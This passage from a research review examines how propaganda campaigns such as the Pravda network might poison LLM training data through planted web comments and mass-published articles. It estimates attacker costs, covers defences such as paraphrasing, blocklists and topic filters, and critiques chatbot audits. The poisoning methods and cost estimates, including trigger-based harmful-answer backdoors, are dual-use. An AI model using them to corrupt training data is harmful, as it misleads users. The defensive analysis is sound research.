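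In the researchers' second sample, 372,883 pages had comments, but only 84,429 of them, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If only those pages count, the inclusion probability drops to about 0.03% and the number of pages a campaign would have to try rises to about 820,000. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already saved, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after someone has posted the comment.

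These corrections all lower the estimate, but commercial developers run their own crawlers and filters, which might keep more comments than Dolma 3's pipeline does. The result is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With Dolma 3's pipeline, getting 250 comments into a corpus takes hundreds of thousands of tries, perhaps a million.

### Rewriting keeps the claim and removes the trigger

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages that had already passed the filters. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and a second model checked whether the planted content was still there.

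Claims that one brand is better than another survived paraphrasing in 65.3% of the documents. Random characters planted to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2%. When harmful answers were tied to a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger in only 6.7%. The results differ because a paraphrase is supposed to keep a paragraph's meaning. A claim is part of that meaning, but a meaningless trigger phrase or a string of random characters looks like an error to correct.

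Rewriting therefore protects best against gibberish, the attack that needs the fewest documents. If a developer rewrote every page this way, the inclusion probability for gibberish would fall to about 0.0016%, and an attacker would have to publish some 16 million pages to get 250 documents into the training data. The probability for a brand claim would fall only from 0.13% to just under 0.09%. Rewriting might also help the claims that survive, because models tend to favour facts written in newspaper style over the same facts written in social media style, and an encyclopedic paraphrase removes signs that a claim came from a comment. Nobody has tested whether rewriting has this effect in pretraining.

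Advertisements are much less likely than comments to reach the training data, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to show text on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because scripts fill them only when a browser opens the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. A small number of slots contained text, but it was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. The chance of capture is therefore practically zero, and so is the inclusion probability, however many pages carry the advertisement.

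### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network publishes far more than the comment campaigns in these calculations. CheckFirst, a Finnish research company that tracks the network, counted 15.05 million articles between June 2023 and late October 2026 (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). The network published 6.8 million articles in 2025, or almost 19,000 a day. It has continued at nearly the same rate in 2026, although the European Union sanctioned the company behind it in July 2025.

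Figures for earlier years are less certain. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) repeats a widely quoted figure of more than 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone, but subtracting the later years from CheckFirst's total leaves only about 3 million for June 2023 to the end of 2024. The 3.6 million appears to be an extrapolation from two days of the network's output. CheckFirst's count could be too low, because it removed possible duplicates and may have missed articles.

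The total is also a poor guide to how much text any one model could learn from in one language. The English-language hub has published 2.4 million articles, about a sixth of the total. The network only reposts what Russian state media and Telegram channels have published, often in machine translation. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in February 2026 twenty of the network's websites carried the same unsupported story about a phone call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister. Most of the coverage was in French or English, and the rest in about nine other languages. Deduplication might leave one or two copies of such a story in an English corpus, since a program that compares wording doesn't recognise a translation.

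DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If the site grew at the same rate as the rest of the network, CheckFirst's count implies that it had published about 1.5 million articles by November 2025, and that Common Crawl had saved just under 3% of them. DFRLab also found that the site's own list of pages was growing much faster than the archived part.

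If the 40,000 pages then passed the rule-based and quality filters at the same rates as pages with comments, about 5,400 would remain, spread over a great many news stories. The number could be several times higher, because news articles may pass the filters more often than the average page with comments. The number would be zero at a company that blocks the network's addresses.

Open state media already supply far more English text than the Pravda network. Li and colleagues found that 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets had passed FineWeb's filters, including later captures of the same pages. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages DFRLab counted. (Li and colleagues' comparison with Ukrainian outlets used a smaller set of 216,000 English articles.) The network copies much of its material from the same state outlets, and in English it mainly adds translated Telegram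 posts and extra copies, on a narrower range of subjects.

DFRLab is more confident than the audit justifies when it says the 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russia. The audit didn't measure the pages' share of the text on any topic, and it couldn't test a model recent enough to have trained on them.

### What a recitation test can prove

A model that can continue a long, distinctive text word for word from its opening has almost certainly trained on a copy, since it wouldn't produce several hundred matching words by chance. Besides the RT article on alleged biological laboratories, Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a 2023 press release from China's state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War. It also gave the phone numbers of public relations firms linked to Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese influence operation. It reproduced nothing from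 Glassbridge's news sites, whose articles Common Crawl had saved as empty pages.

If a model can recite an article, that doesn't show which copy it learned from or how many copies it needed. DFRLab thinks the RT article's 17 captures in 2023 explain the recitation. Common Crawl publishes at most one crawl a month, so some of the captures must come from the same crawl, and deduplication could have removed the repeats. Other websites may also have carried the article. Testing DFRLab's explanation would require comparing many articles with different numbers of captures to see whether the model recites the frequently captured ones more often.

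A model's failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence about its training data than a successful recitation. DFRLab concludes that Doppelgänger, the operation behind Reliable Russian News, "has made little progress in compromising LLMs", because the model recited nothing from the site despite its nearly 10,000 archived pages. But models fail to recite most of what they have trained on. Bergmanis and colleagues gave their own 30-billion-parameter model the first half of each of 965 documents from its training data and compared its continuations with the second halves. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially with the original, and 42 of those were for computer code, mathematics or parallel translations. The other nine were for ordinary text, and some of these overlapped only because the subject was the same or because the page contained standard web code.

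This test was easier than DFRLab's because the model got half of each document as a prompt and had seen the documents at the very end of training. But Llama 3.1 405B is more than 13 times larger, and larger models memorise more.

The more articles testers try without getting a model to recite any, the stronger the evidence that the site's articles weren't in the training data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they were, and that a model recites 5% of the articles it trained on. One failed attempt lowers the chance only to about 49%. Fifty failures on different articles lower it to 7%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the model recites only 1% of the articles it trained on, 50 failures still leave a 38% chance. DFRLab doesn't report how many Reliable Russian News articles it tried, so it is hard to say how much its result should lower the estimate.

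### Keeping planted text out

A developer can stop planted comments most directly by removing all comments when extracting a page's text, though this would also remove much ordinary informal writing from the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, filtering comment sections more strictly, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Developers could also compare successive captures of a page and flag new comments. Website owners can help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these measures.

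The usual defence against a campaign's own websites is a blocklist of addresses, which is easy to apply and works well for known sites if the list is accurate. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched for 306 domains that he associates with the Pravda network. He found 21,998 documents from them, or 30 per million, in the high-quality part of NVIDIA's Nemotron training corpus, and only 2 per million in the low-quality part. His list was probably too broad, so the difference may not mean that the quality filter gives propaganda high scores. The list matched thousands of documents from 2013, long before the network took its present form, and most of the Common Crawl matches were in Ukrainian and Slovak, two languages with well-known newspapers called Pravda. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the Common Crawl matches as hardcore propaganda. A developer who blocked all 306 domains would probably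 lose a lot of legitimate journalism.

Blocklists also miss propaganda on other sites. For *SWARM* (2026), trained readers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported one, because many were on mainstream websites. The Pravda network's material also spreads beyond its own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, four-fifths of them in Russian or Ukrainian. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found 919 outside websites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. A link doesn't add the linked article to the corpus, and some of these pages may criticise the network. But if a Wikipedia editor has restated a claim from one of the network's articles, blocking the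 network won't remove that claim, and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training.

Programs that read the text itself do better, though not well enough to use alone. The best language model in *SWARM* had an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of propaganda a program finds with the share of the texts it flags that are propaganda. If the two were equal, the model would find 73% of the propaganda, and 27% of the texts it flagged would be false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a text about a narrative for one that supported it. Results would also be worse in a full corpus, where propaganda is much rarer than in these search results. Suppose one page in 10,000 is propaganda, and a program finds 73% of it but wrongly flags 1% of other pages. More than 99% of the pages it removes would then be harmless. The corpus would lose only about 1% of its text, which a developer might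 accept, but the lost pages would be concentrated on the same contested subjects as the propaganda.

Meanwhile, reliable text on those subjects can disappear from training data because publishers refuse to let AI companies collect it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 34.2% of media outlets block OpenAI's training crawler, with large differences between reliable and unreliable outlets. The share of hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share of hyperpartisan left-wing content rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. A filter that removes some planted pages may therefore only offset the loss of accurate ones.

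Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde made the most deliberate attempt so far to filter propaganda out of a pretraining corpus when they built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. In every language, they removed pages from blocklisted domains, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text, so they had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Their reason was that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the Russian text that remains online is one-sided whoever wrote it.

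A blocklist lowers the planted topic share, while a topic filter can leave it unchanged. Suppose a corpus has 300 planted pages and 200 accurate ones on a question. A blocklist that catches 80% of the planted pages leaves 60 of them and all 200 accurate ones, so the planted topic share falls from 60% to 23%. A topic filter that removes 90% of all pages on the question leaves 30 planted and 20 accurate ones, so the share is still 60%. The filter can still work, because 30 pages may be too few for the model to learn the claim, and text in the other 33 languages can supply the answer. But the model also loses what independent Russian writers have published on these subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may leave the model with less social and cultural nuance, and that some propaganda probably remains. They haven't tested the finished model for political bias, so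 there is no evidence yet on whether the filtering changed its answers.

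## What audits of chatbots can and cannot show

Most public claims about what planted text does to chatbots come from audits. An auditor asks chatbots about false stories that a campaign has spread and counts how often the chatbots repeat them. Nearly all the chatbots in these audits can search the web while they write, so a false answer may come from a page the chatbot has just found rather than from its training. None of the main audits rules this out. Most were also too small to detect the kind of shift we would expect from training experiments.

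### Why a few pages can be enough

Suppose a chatbot reads the ten top-ranked pages in its search results. If 3,000 pages discuss a question and three of them repeat a false story, the chatbot will probably read none of the three. If those three are the only pages on the question, it will read all of them and nothing that contradicts them. Another thousand copies of the story would then change little, because the chatbot would still read only ten pages.

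A data void is a question on which little reliable text exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that when chatbots searched the web live, a single new page on a thinly covered topic turned up in 31% of their answers. To learn even an undisputed fact in training, a model seems to need to see it a few dozen to a few hundred times. An audit of searching chatbots therefore reveals little about how much text it takes to change the model itself.

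In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) describes a typical case. She is an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen. The pilot didn't exist, and until then the name had been associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century Danish immigrant to the United States. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact. But when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, every chatbot except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

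### NewsGuard's figure of 33%

The most widely quoted audit is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025). Analysts chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and tested each one on ten chatbots with three prompts. One prompt asked neutrally about the claim, another assumed that it was true, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

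The 33% is an average over all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how often someone with an honest question would get a false answer. The average would have been the same if the chatbots had repeated the claims in 10% of answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading ones and 60% to manipulative ones. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

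Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to an article from the network. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link. Some may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases, the chatbot may have accepted the premise of the question, or used other sites with the same story, since the network only reposts other people's material.

When a chatbot did cite the network, the dates sometimes show that the cited article was not in its training data. One chatbot, asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, cited an article dated 20 February 2025. The audit came out in early March, too soon for any developer to have trained a model on that article and released it.

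NewsGuard's report mixes the two routes. It opens by claiming that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but later explains LLM grooming as saturating training data. Some news coverage, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), repeated only the training-data explanation.

### A second audit that found 5%

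For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that major news organisations had debunked, and five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

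Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers (8%), and the link supported a falsehood in just four of these.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and coding scheme, and for relying on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accuse it of lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. This last criticism is only partly right, because NewsGuard's published rules counted an answer as a debunk if it classed the claim as misinformation, and as a failure if it gave only a weaker caution.

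The two audits also used different kinds of questions. NewsGuard's prompt "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. They used no leading or manipulative prompts, and nearly a quarter of their questions were about claims with plenty of reliable coverage. For these reasons alone, one would expect them to find a lower rate.

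Data voids also fill as fact-checkers write about a story. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later tried the Truth Social and effigy questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both called the stories false and linked to fact-checks. The writer calls this test anecdotal, but it shows how quickly an audit can go out of date.

### What the links do and don't explain

All 34 links to the network appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 to questions from NewsGuard and 20 to questions about details from pro-Kremlin stories. The three broad questions produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does, because successful grooming should have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

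That prediction is doubtful, because planted text should have the most effect where little other text exists, whether the model is trained on it or retrieves it. A concentration on obscure questions therefore fits both explanations. The links are better evidence. A model that writes web addresses from memory often invents them, and Alyukov and colleagues found no invented addresses, so the chatbots had probably retrieved the pages.

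The false answers are harder to explain than the links. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers and accounted for 14 of the 21 such cases, but it never linked to the network. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links and supported false claims much less often. A data void that leads Copilot to cite the network doesn't explain why Gemini gave false answers without citing it.

Gemini may have read other sites, guessed, or learned the claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods. But models trained on much the same web text could also do that, so the agreement isn't evidence against training as the source. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the alternatives.

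### The audits of 2026

Demos, a British think tank, published the largest of these audits, *GEO for Geopolitics*, in July 2026. In it, Miller, Perry and Devine studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that poses as a human rights group and is under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that they asked five models about 50 false stories from ten of the foundation's articles, in English, French and German.

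Of about 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aims, 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the story in some way. The 16.6% includes answers that did not endorse the stories but treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.

The models weren't quite the products most people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in the study had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral also distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant.

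Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, attributes the results to retrieval, which he distinguishes from attacks on training data. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, objects that the models could have learned the stories in training and that the test can't distinguish this from retrieval. Miller's explanation is much more likely for answers that cite one of the operation's pages, but the objection is valid for false answers that cite nothing.

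Some audits count links instead of false answers. ISD found that almost one in five answers about Ukraine linked to Russian state sources. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) presents this as propaganda in one answer out of five. But an answer can link to a source and still reject its claims, as most of the answers with links did in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. In a 2026 test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries. Even if those queries were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

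For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's audit of March 2025. The difference doesn't show that chatbots improved, because the two tests used different stories and chatbots, and only the 2025 audit included manipulative prompts.

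| Audit | Material | Answers | False or failed answers | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 stories | 450 | 34% | 48% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions | 416 | 5% | No separate count |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 stories | about 3,000 | 17% | 52% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 stories | 180 | about 25%, including mixed answers | about 75% |

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often than either. Search results are a more useful baseline than an error rate of zero, since someone without a chatbot would probably have used a search engine.

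None of these rates measures how often ordinary users receive false stories, because the auditors chose questions about falsehoods already in circulation. Google made this objection to NPR, calling the questions "rare". The objection is fair for typical use, but not for people who have heard a rumour and want to check it.

### What each side infers about the campaign

NewsGuard agrees with the American Sunlight Project that the Pravda network targets software. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, as telling a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This is reasonable evidence of what some propagandists hope for, but not of their success. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

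They also doubt that the network targets data voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies this material regardless will still fill some voids by accident, and a chatbot that finds its pages there will give the same answer whatever the publisher intended.

The Demos audit's evidence of intent is just as uncertain. Miller reports that 98% of the operation's audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. In reply, flyingpenguin says that a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting and that Demos's own website has it too. If so, the setting is very weak evidence of the operation's aims.

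A larger disagreement is about volume. The American Sunlight Project expects a larger set of narratives to have a better chance of entering a model. In support of a similar view, Sadeghi cites a NewsGuard audit of May 2025, in which some chatbots no longer cited the Pravda network but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now with links to other propaganda sites. She concludes that the saturation of the web with a story matters more than any one source. (NewsGuard sells AI companies data for blocking such stories, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.)

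The same observation can also be evidence against the importance of the network's volume. If chatbots repeat a story without citing any of the network's pages, its millions of articles may not have been necessary, because a few pages elsewhere would have been enough for the chatbots to retrieve the story.

Data voids and deliberate campaigns are compatible explanations, as Sadeghi recognises. A void is a shortage of reliable text, and a campaign is one source of the unreliable text that remains. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. If accurate text can do that, false text might also have an effect, but only a test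 of the planted stories themselves would show whether it does.

### Observations that would separate training from retrieval

The simplest test is to ask a model the same questions with and without search. If a false answer disappears when search is off, it came from retrieval. If it remains, the model may have learned the claim in training, or it may just be agreeing with the question. Auditors can estimate how often a model just agrees by also asking about control stories, equally plausible falsehoods that nobody has published. If a model without search supports 12% of the planted stories and 10% of the controls, training on planted text explains only about 2 percentage points.

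Auditors can also compare models whose training data end before and after a story appeared, again with search off. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so this test needs control stories as well. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rates at which the older and newer models support the planted stories, and c₁ and c₂ their rates for the controls. The estimated effect is

(b₂ − b₁) − (c₂ − c₁)

If support rises from 10% to 16% for the planted stories and from 10% to 13% for the controls, the effect is 3 points. But the newer training data may also contain fact-checks of the planted stories and not of the controls. The result then combines the effects of the falsehoods and their corrections, and it can be close to zero even if the planted text had some influence.

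Neither comparison shows which website a model learned a story from. To find out, auditors need claims that only one website published. The question about 13 laboratories in Armenia comes close, but Alyukov and colleagues asked it of chatbots that could search the web. Such claims must also be rare on a network that publishes no original articles. Auditors might be able to use a name garbled in the network's machine translations, since the original article wouldn't contain the garbled version.

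DFRLab avoided the problem of live search by using a base model, but tested only whether the model would recite text. Outsiders who audit the big commercial chatbots also depend on developers to let them switch search off and to publish accurate training cut-off dates.

### How many prompts an audit needs

To detect a shift, an audit has to compare two groups of answers, such as answers about planted stories and about controls. The number of independent prompts needed in each group is approximately

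n ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the average rate of false answers in the two groups, and δ is the difference the audit should be able to detect. The formula assumes the usual 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the usual 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real difference of size δ.

The factor of 16 follows from these standards. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for the audit to meet both standards. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

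If a chatbot gives a particular answer 50% of the time on average, an audit needs about 400 prompts per group to detect a shift of 10 percentage points and about 10,000 to detect a shift of 2 points. An audit needs fewer prompts when the answer is rare. At an average rate of 5%, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 1,900 prompts per group.

These numbers are large compared with the size of the audits. If Alyukov and colleagues had divided their 416 answers into two equal groups, with an average rate of 5%, they could have detected a difference of about 6 points but would probably have missed a rise from 4% to 6%. Detecting the 2.6-point preference that remained after post-training in Graf and colleagues' largest model would take about 5,900 prompts per group. So an audit of a few hundred answers that finds no effect of training can't rule out an effect of that size.

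### Why repeated prompts count for less

The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but auditors ask many times about the same few stories. If a chatbot has found a misleading page about one story, asking about that story ten more times mostly measures the effect of the same page again and gives no information about other stories.

The standard correction divides the number of answers by a factor that depends on how alike they are:

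effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

N is the total number of answers, m is the number per story, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same story. The answers count as N independent observations if ρ is 0, but only as many as there are stories if ρ is 1.

Alyukov and colleagues published enough data to estimate ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question. Copilot linked to the Pravda network in 28 of its 104 answers, or 27%. If the links had appeared at random, two answers to the same question would have differed in whether they linked to the network about 39% of the time. They differed only 3–4% of the time, which implies that ρ is about 0.9. Copilot behaved almost as if it always linked to the network on three or four of the 13 questions and never on the rest. With eight answers to each question, the 104 answers therefore gave only about as much information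 as 14 independent ones.

A chatbot's answers can agree often without being correlated. If only 5% of answers are false, two unrelated answers agree about 90% of the time, because both are usually correct. Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons, while unrelated answers would have differed in about 23%. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.3, so its 104 answers gave about as much information as 35 independent ones.

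The Demos audit had about 60 answers for each of its 50 stories. If all 3,000 answers had been independent, a comparison of two equal groups could have detected a difference as small as about 4 percentage points at the overall rate of 16.6%. If answers about the same story had a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 would provide only as much information as about 230 independent answers. A comparison between two sets of 25 stories could then detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The stories also came from only ten articles, which probably reduces the effective number of independent answers further.

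Using the same stories in both groups helps, because differences between the stories largely cancel out. Auditors can do this when they compare search on with search off, but not when they compare planted stories with controls, which are different stories by definition. Repeating the prompts more often can't make up for this, because the effective sample size never exceeds the number of stories divided by the correlation, ρ. With ρ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, detecting a 2-point difference between planted stories and controls would take at least 2,000 stories of each kind.
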